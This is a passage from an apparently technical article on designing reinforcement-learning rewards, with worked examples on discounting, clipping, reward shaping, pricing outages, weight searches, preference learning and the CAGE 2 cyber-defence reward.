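*A Dynamic Vertical Scaling Strategy for Distributed Stream Processing Applications in Edge* (dos Santos, Kayser and Ferreto, 2026) describes a more complicated case, in which an agent adjusts the processor capacity of an application that handles a continuous stream of sensor data. While the response time is within its limit, the agent earns up to 0.5 for meeting the limit and up to 1.5 for using little capacity. During a violation, it earns neither and receives a penalty of up to 5, depending on the violation's severity.

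Suppose a mild violation has a written penalty of 1. An agent using the minimum capacity also loses a reward of 0.5 and an efficiency reward of 1.5, so the violation lowers its total reward by 3. An agent with plenty of spare capacity was earning no efficiency reward, so the same violation lowers its total by only 1.5. A separate bonus for returning to normal then restores up to 1. The effective weight of a violation therefore depends on how the agent was running the system beforehand, so no single number in the reward describes it.

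Bonuses can also encourage an agent to stop work too early. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model draws an image, then checks and edits it until it declares the image finished. At first the reward function subtracted 0.5 for approving a wrong image and gave no bonus for approving a correct one, so stopping broke even only if the model was certain the image was correct. The researchers then added a bonus for approving a correct image and a penalty for editing one, which lowered the break-even confidence from 100% to 50%. The model began to approve images it could still have repaired, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. A bonus for closing an incident could likewise lead an agent that repairs servers to close incidents too early.

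### Discounting

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of its written value. A hundred steps last 25 minutes if the agent acts every 15 seconds, but less than two minutes if it acts every second. To discount penalties at the same rate in real time after shortening the step from 15 seconds to one, a designer has to raise the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.9993. The Azure machine crashed 31 hours after a warning. For an agent that decides once a minute with a factor of 0.99, a penalty that far away shrinks to less than a hundred-millionth of its written value.

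In the offloading study, a single penalty for all classes did even worse with a discount factor of 0.99. In the largest system, a perfect learner using that penalty went from 118% to 174% above the optimum. With the corrected weights, the gap in that system grew from 0.1% to 4.1%, and it stayed within 1% in the other three systems.

Discounting can also prevent an agent from ever doing a necessary job. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, work out conditions under which this happens, and argue that designers should define the true cost of each outcome instead of inserting arbitrary parameters. Suppose a degraded service incurs a penalty of 1 per step until the agent repairs it, and the repair incurs a penalty of 150. Without discounting, the penalties for leaving the service degraded exceed the repair penalty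 after 150 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of these penalties adds up to only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent never makes the repair.

Discounting may also penalise an agent that investigates before it acts. *ProCredit* (2026) calls discounting a length tax because, at a factor of 0.95, each extra turn reduces the value of later rewards by 5%. Language-model agents trained with discounting took fewer turns and lost accuracy, mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty.

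The discount factor makes no difference when the best action is also best in the short term. In a fault-repair problem from *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026), agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 had the same best action in every state, because repairing a fault at once was better even in the short term.

### Clipping

Some programs stabilise training by clipping rewards, which means replacing any reward outside a set range with the nearest limit. With limits of −1 and 1, an outage penalty of 10 becomes 1, the same as a penalty that was already 1. If running a spare server carries a penalty of 0.1 per step, the outage penalty equals 100 steps of running the server before clipping and only 10 steps afterwards.

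van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, saw the effect in video games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost is worth at least 100 points and a pellet 25, but a well-known learning program clipped both to 1. Its agent showed no more interest in ghosts than in pellets. When van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping and rescaled the numbers inside the learning program instead, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. The change didn't help everywhere. In *Time Pilot*, the agent without clipping went after the large rewards and ended with a lower score, which the researchers attribute partly to a discount factor that made it short-sighted.

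Dividing every reward by the same number is safer than clipping because it keeps the ratios between rewards, but that number must stay the same throughout training. GRPO broke this rule by dividing separately for each group of answers, so He and colleagues removed that step.

Clipping the sum of several terms causes a different problem. If the lower limit is −6 and an outage alone contributes −6, nothing else the agent does wrong during that step adds to the penalty.

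### One event in two terms

Knox and colleagues warn about rewards that count the same outcome twice. Their example is a self-driving car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. A collision triggers both, so damage to the car counts double. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into parts and removing only the part that the repair penalty already includes. Deleting either penalty entirely would remove too much, because the collision penalty also covers harm to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

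Response time often appears more than once in rewards for cloud services. *SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assign computing resources to a chain of machine learning services. One term in its reward penalises any rise in response time, and a second penalises exceeding the agreed limit. A third is based on how the result compares with the best combinations of speed and cost so far.

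Suppose the limit and the normal response time are both 200 milliseconds, and a decision raises the response time from 180 to 300. The second term, which penalises exceeding the limit, is 1 − (300/200)², or −1.25. With a weight of 1, the first term adds (180 − 300)/200, or −0.6. The third term subtracts at least 0.2 more if the decision moves the system from one of the best combinations to a worse one. In that case, the total penalty is at least 2.05, about 64% more than the penalty for exceeding the limit alone.

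Another term in the same reward works in the opposite direction. It gives the agent a bonus for changing resources during a violation, and the bonus grows with the violation's severity. As written, the bonus depends on the size of the change but not its direction, so removing a server brings as large a bonus as adding one. The other terms therefore have to make adding a server the better choice.

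### Constants and episodes that end early

If an outage ends a simulated episode, the agent avoids all the penalties it would have received afterwards. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, running the service carries a penalty of 0.5 per step, and an outage carries a penalty of 50. After 50 steps, the remaining running penalties total 75, so causing an outage leaves the agent 25 better off. After 150 steps, they total only 25, so an outage leaves it 25 worse off. The written penalty for an outage is 50 throughout, but the effective penalty rises from −25 at step 50 to 25 at step 150.

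*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends an extra penalty for ending early or a bonus for every step the agent survives. In the example above, the outage penalty would have to be more than 100, the most the agent could save. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and found that 1 worked best. With no bonus, the walker had trouble discovering how to walk, and with too large a bonus, it neglected the rest of its reward. For a service that comes back after an outage, the simplest remedy is to keep the simulation running and penalise the downtime.

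When software infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, the constant added to the reward at every step can be arbitrary. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that changing this constant may determine whether ending the task is desirable without affecting how well the reward fits those choices.

### The shape of the penalty

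A penalty can be fixed, or it can grow with the size of the violation. Take three penalties for a response time that exceeds its limit. The fixed one is always 1. The linear one equals the excess as a share of the limit, and the quadratic one, which Su and colleagues use, is the square of the response time divided by the limit, minus 1. They lead to different choices between one bad interval and two milder ones:

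| Penalty | One interval at 2 times the limit | Two intervals at 1.5 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 2 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 2.5 |

With a fixed penalty, the agent concentrates the harm. Once a request has missed its limit, delaying it further adds no penalty, so the agent may as well leave it until last. The offloading study's penalties work this way, since a task one millisecond late counts the same as one a full second late. A quadratic penalty makes the agent spread the delay over more intervals, which causes more violations but milder ones.

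When Su and colleagues replaced their quadratic penalty with a linear one, the number of requests handled fell by 4.1% and the response time of the slowest 1% rose by 6.6%. They conclude that the quadratic shape creates the urgency the agent needs. But the quadratic penalty is more than twice the linear one at every violation shown in the table. Unless they gave the linear penalty a larger weight to compensate, we can't tell the effect of the shape from the effect of a smaller penalty.

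### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, because the outcomes that matter come too late or too rarely to guide learning. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers on self-driving cars they reviewed. They examined eight of these in detail, and none explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the outcomes the designers wanted.

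Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of hint that doesn't change the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the system moves from state s to state s′. Suppose the potential is 5 for each healthy server and γ is 1. The agent loses 5 when a server fails and earns 5 when it repairs one. A failure followed by a repair adds nothing overall, so the agent can't profit from the hint by letting servers fail.

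A plain bonus of 5 for every repair lacks this protection, because the agent collects it without first losing reward for the failure. Ng and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, and so learned to ride in circles.

The potentials also cancel over a whole episode, so the discounted hints from n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. The starting potential is the same for every policy, and the final term shrinks to zero if the task never ends and the discount factor is below one. The effective weights therefore stay the same, including any that were wrong to begin with. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of added reward is safe in every system, although some may be harmless in a particular one. The offloading study's bonus for finishing on time is not potential-based.

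The guarantee can fail when training stops after a set number of steps. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the potential of the last state then remains in the total. In the server example, an agent would gain 5 by repairing a server just before the cut-off, even if the repair had no other value. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes this gain.

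### Calculating effective weights

A designer can check a reward before training anything. Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the higher total to the crash. The same method gives effective weights:

1. Write down the whole reward, including bonuses, clipping limits, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely described all of this thoroughly.
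2. Pick an event and describe two courses of events that differ only in whether it happens.
3. Add up the reward for each, step by step, until the two courses are the same again or the episode ends. Apply the clipping to each step and then the discounting.
4. Subtract one total from the other. The difference is the effective weight. Repeat the calculation for mild and severe events, for events early and late in the episode, and for a system with and without spare capacity.
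5. Compare the ratios with the ones the operator wants, and change the penalties or remove the terms that cause the difference.

An example agent runs a service on three servers. Its reward is +1 for each step the service is up, −10 for each step of outage and −0.1 per step for each server. The program clips rewards below −5, and the discount factor is 0.99. On paper, preventing one step of outage is worth 10, the same as the penalty for running a fourth server for 100 steps.

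A normal step brings a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A step of outage brings −10.3, which is clipped to −5, so the outage has an effective weight of 5.7, the difference between the two. If the outage comes 100 steps from now, discounting reduces this weight to about 2.1. The penalty for running a fourth server over those 100 steps shrinks only from 10 to about 6.3, because much of it is incurred early. The agent would therefore lose about three times as much reward by running the server as by suffering the outage, so it would not add the server even if the outage were certain.

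## How designers choose the numbers

Golla and colleagues took the operator's weights of 10 and 2 as given and asked whether the reward reproduced them. Real operators rarely have such numbers, so the designer has to derive the weights from what operators do know. That may be what an outage costs, how much delay they would accept to avoid one, or which of two bad weeks was worse.

### Putting a price on an outage

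If every term of the reward is in the same currency, the designer can add the terms without weights. Knox and colleagues suggest this for self-driving cars, with a reward equal to the expected change in net profit for everyone the drive affects. Some of the necessary prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per life to value small reductions in the risk of a fatal accident.

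Suppose an hour's outage costs an online shop $10,000 and a spare server costs $0.50 an hour. Running the spare for an hour is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a one-hour outage by more than 1 in 20,000. Designers can also convert existing weights into money. In the autoscaler reward of Zhang and colleagues, an hour of violations counts as much as 100 replica-hours. If a replica costs $0.10 an hour, that values an hour of poor service at $10. The owner of a busy shop would see that $10 is too low, but might see nothing wrong with weights of 1 and 0.01.

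An outage is harder to price than a server. One option is to use the compensation in a service level agreement (SLA), a contract that promises a level of service. Suppose a customer pays $1,000 a month and gets a 10% credit if the service is up for less than 99.9% of a 30-day month. A two-hour outage then costs the provider $100, but if the customer loses $5,000 in sales every hour, it costs the customer $10,000.

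The credits also come in steps. The provider owes nothing for the first 43 minutes of downtime in the month. After that it owes $100, and the amount doesn't rise again until downtime passes 7.2 hours. An agent trained on these credits would have little reason to end a one-hour outage quickly. Many cloud providers also pay credits only to customers who claim them, which further reduces the provider's cost but not the harm from the outage.

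A direct estimate of downtime cost covers lost sales, staff time and customers who leave for good. A common shortcut is to divide yearly revenue by the hours in a year, which gives $1,000 an hour for a company that earns $8.76 million. The result is too high for an outage at three in the morning and too low for one during a sale. It also doesn't account for buyers who come back an hour later or customers who never return. Penalising the agent for each failed request instead of each minute of downtime removes part of the error, because the penalty then rises with traffic.

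Electricity companies and regulators use the *value of lost load*, an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of supply. Suppose this value is $10,000 per megawatt-hour, and a fault would cut off 5 megawatts of demand for two hours. The loss would be $100,000, so it is worth spending $2,000 on a backup generator that prevents it if the chance of the fault is above 2%. Economists estimate the value by asking customers what they would pay, or by dividing the value of what businesses produce by the electricity they use. Both methods give averages, but a sleeping household loses far less than a factory. An agent that uses one figure for everyone will therefore take too much risk with some customers' supply and too little with others'.

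### Error budgets

Some operators find it easier to say how much disruption they accept than what it costs. Site reliability engineering, an approach Google developed for running large services, starts from a target called a service level objective. The disruption that the target allows is the *error budget*. A target of 99.9% over 30 days gives a budget of 43.2 minutes. While some of the budget remains, engineers may release new features and take other risks. Once they have used it up, they hold back risky changes until the service has recovered.

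Findeisen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Autopilot, the system Google uses to set processor and memory limits for its computing jobs. Google's cluster manager publishes a maximum expected rate for evicting tasks from their machines. The actual rate is lower, and Autopilot uses the difference to experiment with tighter limits. Running out of memory kills a task, but an occasional kill is acceptable while Autopilot tests what a job needs.

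A downtime budget is measured in minutes, so the designer has to work out a price per minute before using it as a weight. Suppose each software update has a 2% chance of causing a 20-minute outage. Each update then uses 0.4 minutes of the budget on average, and a monthly budget of 43.2 minutes covers 108 updates. An operator who turns down a 109th update worth $200 is valuing a minute of downtime at $500 or more. In a month with only 50 useful updates, the budget doesn't run out and the implied price is zero. A fixed weight of $500 a minute can therefore match the budget in one month and be far too strict in another.

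### Trading delay for reliability

An operator may have no price for an outage but still know how long they would wait to avoid one. *BALLAST* turns that answer into a weight. Its agents choose how long the servers wait before calling an election when their leader goes silent. Until a new leader is in place, the service can't accept new data, but waiting too briefly can lead several servers to stand at once and split the vote. The reward for each attempt is

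r = w₁ · (success) − w₂ · (delay in milliseconds) − w₃ · (failed election)

The success weight w₁ is 1. The rule sets w₂ to 1/ΔT, where ΔT is the extra delay the operator would accept in exchange for one successful election. If the operator would accept 500 milliseconds, w₂ is 1/500, or 0.002.

This calculation leaves out the third term. Because w₃ is also 1, the reward is 2 higher when an attempt succeeds than when it fails. The agent will therefore trade up to 1,000 milliseconds for a successful election, twice what the operator said. Setting w₂ to (w₁ + w₃)/ΔT, which is 0.004, corrects this.

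The simulations in *BALLAST* include that value. In a scenario with repeated network failures, raising w₂ from 0.002 to 0.004 shortened the average recovery by 15% and cut the share of time without a working leader by 8.5%. Doubling w₃, the penalty for a failed election, made recovery 17% faster but raised the rate of failed elections by 7.7%. Removing that penalty also raised the rate, by 4.8%. These comparisons have no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the differences. Each server also learns separately and changes the conditions under which the others learn, so a heavier penalty on an event doesn't necessarily make it rarer.

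The best weights also depended on the network. Removing both penalties made recovery 18% faster in the main test scenario but 20% slower in one where the network split and rejoined. An operator can use an exchange rate to state what they want, but the agent still has to learn how to achieve it under local conditions. The rate is also constant, so an operator who would wait half a second for one successful election is assumed to be willing to wait five seconds for ten, though they might not agree to that if asked directly.

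### Asking what risk is acceptable

Designers can also reverse the indifference calculation from Knox and colleagues, by asking the operator for an acceptable probability of an outage and working back to the penalty. Suppose a successful update is worth 1, leaving the software alone is worth 0, and an outage is worth −99. If q is the chance of an outage, the expected reward for updating is

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−99) = 1 − 100q

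Suppose an agent gains 1 when an action succeeds and loses 99 when it causes an outage. If the probability of an outage is q, the expected reward is (1 − q) − 99q, or 1 − 100q. This is zero when q is 1%, so the agent accepts up to one outage in 100 attempts. An operator who would accept only one in 10,000 needs a penalty of 9,999. In general, accepting one outage in N attempts means setting the penalty at N − 1 times the gain.

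People find it hard to say whether they would accept an outage risk of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but their past decisions give some guidance. If an operator routinely approves a type of change that causes an outage once in 500 attempts and forbids an equally useful one that does so once in 20, the penalty should be between 19 and 499 times the gain. The same method can check cost estimates. If an update is worth $50 and the estimated cost of an outage is $10,000, the break-even risk is one in 201. An operator who refuses anything above one in 1,000 is behaving as if an outage cost about $50,000, so either the estimate leaves out some costs or the operator is more cautious than their costs justify.

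Knox and colleagues used past decisions in a similar way to judge nine published rewards for self-driving cars. They converted each break-even probability into kilometres per crash. For example, if a car completes 99 trips of 10 kilometres for every trip that ends in a crash halfway, it drives 995 kilometres per crash. They compared the results with estimates for sober and drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The law lets these teenagers drive sober but not drunk, so society's tolerance for crashes should lie between the two rates.

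Seven of the nine rewards scored a crash higher than staying parked, so driving scored higher than staying parked at any crash rate. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving scored higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers. One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards.

Designers may have set such low penalties because a car that crashes often early in training can learn from a heavy penalty that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. With either method, the final agent still has the risk tolerance that people chose.

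An operator's answers about acceptable risk don't always fit a single weight. With a penalty of 99 for an outage, an agent that accepts a 1% risk for a gain of 1 also accepts a 9% risk for a gain of 10. An operator who would never accept a 9% risk of an outage, however large the gain, wants a limit on that risk as well as a penalty.

### Searching for weights

When nobody can state a trade-off in advance, designers can train agents with many different weights and choose among the results. Eskandarpour and Soleimani did this for a simulated 5G network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoS Aware Load Balancing* (2025). Their agent steers phones from crowded cells to emptier ones while balancing six measures: throughput, fairness between cells, delay, lost packets, jitter (variation in delay) and handovers (phones switching cells).

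Eskandarpour and Soleimani first converted each measure to a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. They took candidate settings from a coarse grid, with the six weights in each setting adding up to 1. They trained each setting with the same budget and several random seeds. They then rejected any setting whose average delay exceeded 25 milliseconds or whose average packet loss exceeded 5%. Next they removed every setting that was *dominated*, meaning that another did at least as well on all six measures and better on at least one. The remaining settings form a Pareto frontier. Finally, they chose the setting on this frontier closest to an ideal point that combines the best score achieved on each measure.

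A simplified case with two measures shows how the last two steps work:

| Setting | Throughput score | Delay score | Distance from ideal (0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | dominated by B |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The procedure selects B. In the 5G study, it produced weights of 0.35 for throughput, 0.20 each for fairness and delay, 0.10 each for packet loss and jitter, and 0.05 for handovers. The handover weight is small partly because a separate penalty discourages abrupt steering changes.

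The search is reproducible, but it still contains value judgements. Measuring distance from the ideal gives all six scores equal importance, and the scores depend on how widely the candidates varied. If their average delays range from 20 to 24 milliseconds and their packet losses from 1% to 5%, then 4 milliseconds of delay count as much as four percentage points of lost packets, though no operator chose that trade-off. The operator's priorities enter only through the two limits. Because these limits apply to averages, a setting with rare but severe congestion could pass.

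The reward also clips its scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles of a set of reference measurements, so a delay slightly beyond the upper limit counts the same as one ten times longer. Those extreme delays may matter most to an operator worried about outages.

Searching for weights also takes a lot of computation, because testing each combination means training new agents. An evenly spaced grid that contains the selected weights needs steps of 0.05 or smaller, which gives at least 53,130 combinations of six weights. A designer would have to sample from such a grid rather than try every combination.

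### Autopilot's three costs

Google avoided most of that expense with Autopilot, which by 2020 managed jobs that accounted for over 48% of the resources used across Google's machines. One version borrows ideas from reinforcement learning. It uses a job's recent memory or processor use to score every possible limit by a weighted sum of three costs. An *overrun* is a measurement above the limit, which may mean delayed requests and lost users. An *underrun* is a measurement below it, which means Google is paying for unused machines. The third cost is a fixed penalty for changing the limit, because a task with a new limit may no longer fit on its machine.

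Suppose a job has 100 tasks. In the last five minutes, 60 of them reached a peak of about 2 gigabytes of memory, 38 reached 3 gigabytes and 2 reached 6. With an underrun weight of 1, the costs before any charge for a change are:

| Limit | Overruns | Underruns | Cost if an overrun counts 10 | Cost if an overrun counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 40 | 0 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 3 GB | 2 | 60 | 80 | 120 |
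| 6 GB | 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Tripling the overrun weight moves the best limit from 3 to 6 gigabytes. If the limit is currently 3 gigabytes, the move lowers the total penalty by 22, so the limit changes only if the penalty for changing it is below 22. The real system also uses older measurements and adds a safety margin. Its penalties depend on how many measurements fall above or below the limit, not on how far, so a task that uses 4 gigabytes less than its limit adds no more to the total than one that uses 1 gigabyte less.

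Findeisen and colleagues say that the weights roughly correspond to the dollar value of lost opportunities and of infrastructure, but the team chose them by experiment rather than calculating them from a price list. They replayed saved records from representative jobs with every combination of weights in a chosen range, looking for one that used machines much more fully than simpler methods did, with about as many overruns and changes of limit. Engineers then manually examined the jobs with unusually bad results and, if they found the behaviour unacceptable, gave those jobs more importance in the next round of the search.

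Replaying records takes little effort because Autopilot can calculate afterwards how well almost any limit would have worked. The 5G agent cannot do this because its actions change where the phones go next. The replays miss some consequences, though. When a task runs out of memory, for example, its work may move to other tasks, or users may leave. Findeisen and colleagues accepted this error because such events were rare and they monitored the live system.

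Job owners can adjust the trade-off without seeing any weights. Autopilot's simpler method, which sets limits from statistics of past use, has several levels of tolerance for running out of memory. At the "low" level, the limit covers the 98th percentile of memory use, weighted towards periods of heavy use. At the "minimal" level, it covers the recent peak. Most large jobs start at "low" and small ones at "minimal", but their owners can change the level.

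Jobs under Autopilot left 23% of their reserved memory unused on average, compared with 46% for jobs with manually set limits, and severe memory failures affected a tenth as many jobs. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so Findeisen and colleagues also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. The average share of memory these jobs left unused fell from 75% to 20%, and the total they wasted fell from the memory of 1,870 machines to that of 162.

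### Learning weights from comparisons

Operators who can't put a dollar value on avoiding a minute of outage can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Suppose one week had 10 minutes of outage and cost $500 to run, while another had 30 minutes and cost $300. An operator who prefers the first week would pay $200 to avoid 20 minutes of outage, so avoiding each minute is worth more than $10 to them. The same operator might prefer the second week if the first cost $900, which would put the value between $10 and $30, and more comparisons would narrow that range.

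People's answers aren't perfectly consistent, so learning methods treat them as partly random. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers outcome A to outcome B is

1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

U is the total value of each outcome. If two outcomes have the same U, the operator has a 50% probability of choosing either one. If their U values differ by 2, the probability of choosing the higher-valued outcome is 88%. Software then looks for the weights that make the operator's actual answers most likely.

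This model doesn't let an operator say that two outcomes can't be compared, for example because one is safer and the other is cheaper. Designers often discard such answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses them as evidence of a conflict between goals. In its model, the operator has several objectives, each a different mix of measured features such as minutes of outage and dollars spent. The operator can answer that one outcome is better, that the two are equal, or that they can't be compared.

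Drago and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently varied set of comparisons, the answers determine the operator's overall value for every outcome but don't determine the separate objectives. With two objectives, the designer still can't tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

The ambiguity arises because the model compares two outcomes using only the total difference in value and how unevenly that difference is spread across the objectives. Suppose one week is better than another by 2 on reliability but worse by 1 on cost and by 1 on speed, for a total difference of 0. A difference of +1.73 on reliability, −1.73 on cost and 0 on speed has the same total and almost exactly the same spread, so the model predicts the same answers. A designer can therefore recover the overall weight on each feature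 and train one agent with it, but can't reliably separate reliability from cost and speed to rebalance them later.

These results assume that the operator's answers follow the model and that there is enough data. With four measured features, the pairs must differ in at least ten distinct ways. "Can't compare" answers also make the fitting harder, because the software may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

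Comparisons can also pass people's biases on to the agent. Developers who hear complaints about repairs but not about the outages those repairs prevent, as at Azure, would probably teach an agent to repair too rarely. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well any reward agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the score may be misleading if the stated preferences aren't the person's real ones. Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward fully without already knowing the right one, but they recommend checks such as calculating the break-even risk of a crash.

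### Trial and error

Most designers use trial and error rather than any of these methods. They write down some weights, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers until they are satisfied. Knox and colleagues heard from researchers on eight of the driving papers, all of whom had designed their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. The resulting numbers are often hard to interpret, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out for collision penalties.

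Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward could be *overfit*, meaning that it works well with the algorithm and settings used to tune it but badly with others. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such rewards while changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. Some rewards produced high scores in one setup and low scores in another, and the rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated between setups.

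Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for this kind of task, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Of these experts, 68% overfit the reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy didn't do what they intended. The researchers trace some of these mistakes to the experts' tendency to rate how good each situation was compared with the others, whereas the agent maximises the total reward over time.

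Ratings that rank outcomes in the right order can still produce the wrong behaviour. For example, a designer might rate each step on a service's main system at 1, each step on its slower backup at 0.9 and each step of outage at −1. If the service is on the backup and returning to the main system takes one step of outage, switching loses 1.9 now and gains 0.1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later gains are worth 9.9, so the agent switches back. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only 0.9, so it stays on the backup forever. A designer who tested only with a factor of 0.99 would have no reason to suspect the ratings.

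Systematic searches can overfit too. Eskandarpour and Soleimani trained every candidate with the same algorithm, PPO, so their weights may suit PPO better than they suit the network. Knox and colleagues add that designers probably train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, so the tuning conditions differ from the final ones.

Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching an agent. The designer may be tuning hints kept separate from the outcomes they care about, or may have learned something about the goal from the agent's behaviour, such as that users mind ten short interruptions more than one long one. Neither reason applies when a designer raises the outage penalty because the agent hasn't yet learned to prevent outages. If a designer doubles a correct penalty to make up for a weak algorithm and later switches to a better algorithm,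 the new agent will refuse updates at about half the risk the operator would accept.

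## What trained agents did when disruption was penalised

Software that defends a computer network often has to cause a small disruption to prevent a larger one. Wiping a machine removes an intruder, but nobody can use the machine in the meantime. CAGE Challenge 2 is one of the most popular simulators in which an agent learns to make this choice.

### The CAGE 2 reward

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge, which is set in a simulated network of 13 machines that supports a factory. The network has three sections: one for user computers, one for the enterprise servers that support them, and one for the operational server the factory depends on. The attacker starts with full control of one user computer, which the defender can't take back, and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

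At each step, the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can look for intruders or set up decoys that slow the attacker down. It can remove an intruder that has not yet gained full control of a machine. It can also restore the machine, which works even when the intruder has full control. The reward for each step is

r = −0.1 · (hosts lost) − (servers lost) − (restore) − 10 · (successful attack)

"Lost" means under the attacker's full control, and the count of hosts excludes the one the attacker starts with. The restore term is 1 if the defender restored a machine on that step, and represents the interruption to the machine's users. The last term is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server.

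A successful attack counts as much as ten restores. Restoring a lost server reduces the total penalty if it keeps the attacker out for more than one step. Restoring a user computer has to keep the attacker out for more than ten steps to do the same, unless it also stops the attacker from spreading. The immediate penalties favour defending the servers, although the attacker has to go through the user computers to reach them.

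Teams submitted 18 agents to the challenge, and the organisers could evaluate 16. One of the simulated attackers did nothing, which tested whether a defender would leave a healthy network alone. Another knew the network's layout and took the shortest route to the operational server. Over 100 steps against this attacker, the best entry lost an average of between 11 and 12 points from a perfect score of zero.

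### Training with and without weights

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether a defender needs such a detailed reward. They compared five kinds:

- The *clean-network reward* gives +1 for each step on which no machine is compromised. In CAGE 2, the attacker must also still be in the user section.
- The *disaster penalty* gives −1 only when the attacker holds every machine or, in CAGE 2, when it disrupts the operational server.
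- The *combined reward* contains both of these terms.
- The *per-machine penalty* gives −1 for each compromised machine.
- The *weighted reward* also charges the defender for its own actions. In CAGE 2, it is the formula above.

Bates and colleagues call the clean-network, disaster and combined rewards sparse, and the other two dense. They used two simulators, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE. Yawning Titan simulates an abstract network, which they set up as a chain of 2 to 50 machines facing an attacker whose attacks never fail. MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2 with the same rules and fewer bugs.

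For each reward and setting, they trained 25 agents from different random starting points and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Total rewards can't be compared between agents that learned from different rewards, so they counted compromised machines instead. Their count includes machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step, which the usual rewards miss. They also averaged the worst 5% of cases. The results for PPO were:

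| Reward | Yawning Titan, average compromised | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average compromised | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Combined | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Per-machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| Weighted | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Disaster penalty | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

In Yawning Titan, agents trained with the clean-network and combined rewards did much better than the rest. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first on each step, the best possible score is 0.9 compromised machines. All 25 agents trained with the clean-network reward reached it, as did all 25 trained with the combined reward. No agent trained with the per-machine penalty or the weighted reward reached it, and the two groups averaged 12.5 and 10.1 compromised machines respectively. The per-machine penalty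 measures almost the same thing as the researchers' score, so its agents did badly because they failed to learn a good policy, not because the penalty gave them the wrong priorities.

The average scores in MiniCAGE are much closer. The 95% confidence intervals for the clean-network reward (1.24 to 1.34) and the weighted reward (1.31 to 1.51) overlap slightly. The behaviour behind these averages differs far more. The table shows averages per episode:

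| | Clean-network | Combined | Disaster penalty | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores of user computers | 62.9 | 62.9 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Restores of enterprise servers | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 57.4 |
| Restores of the operational server | 0.4 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| All restores | 66.3 | 75.2 | 28.6 | 85.6 |
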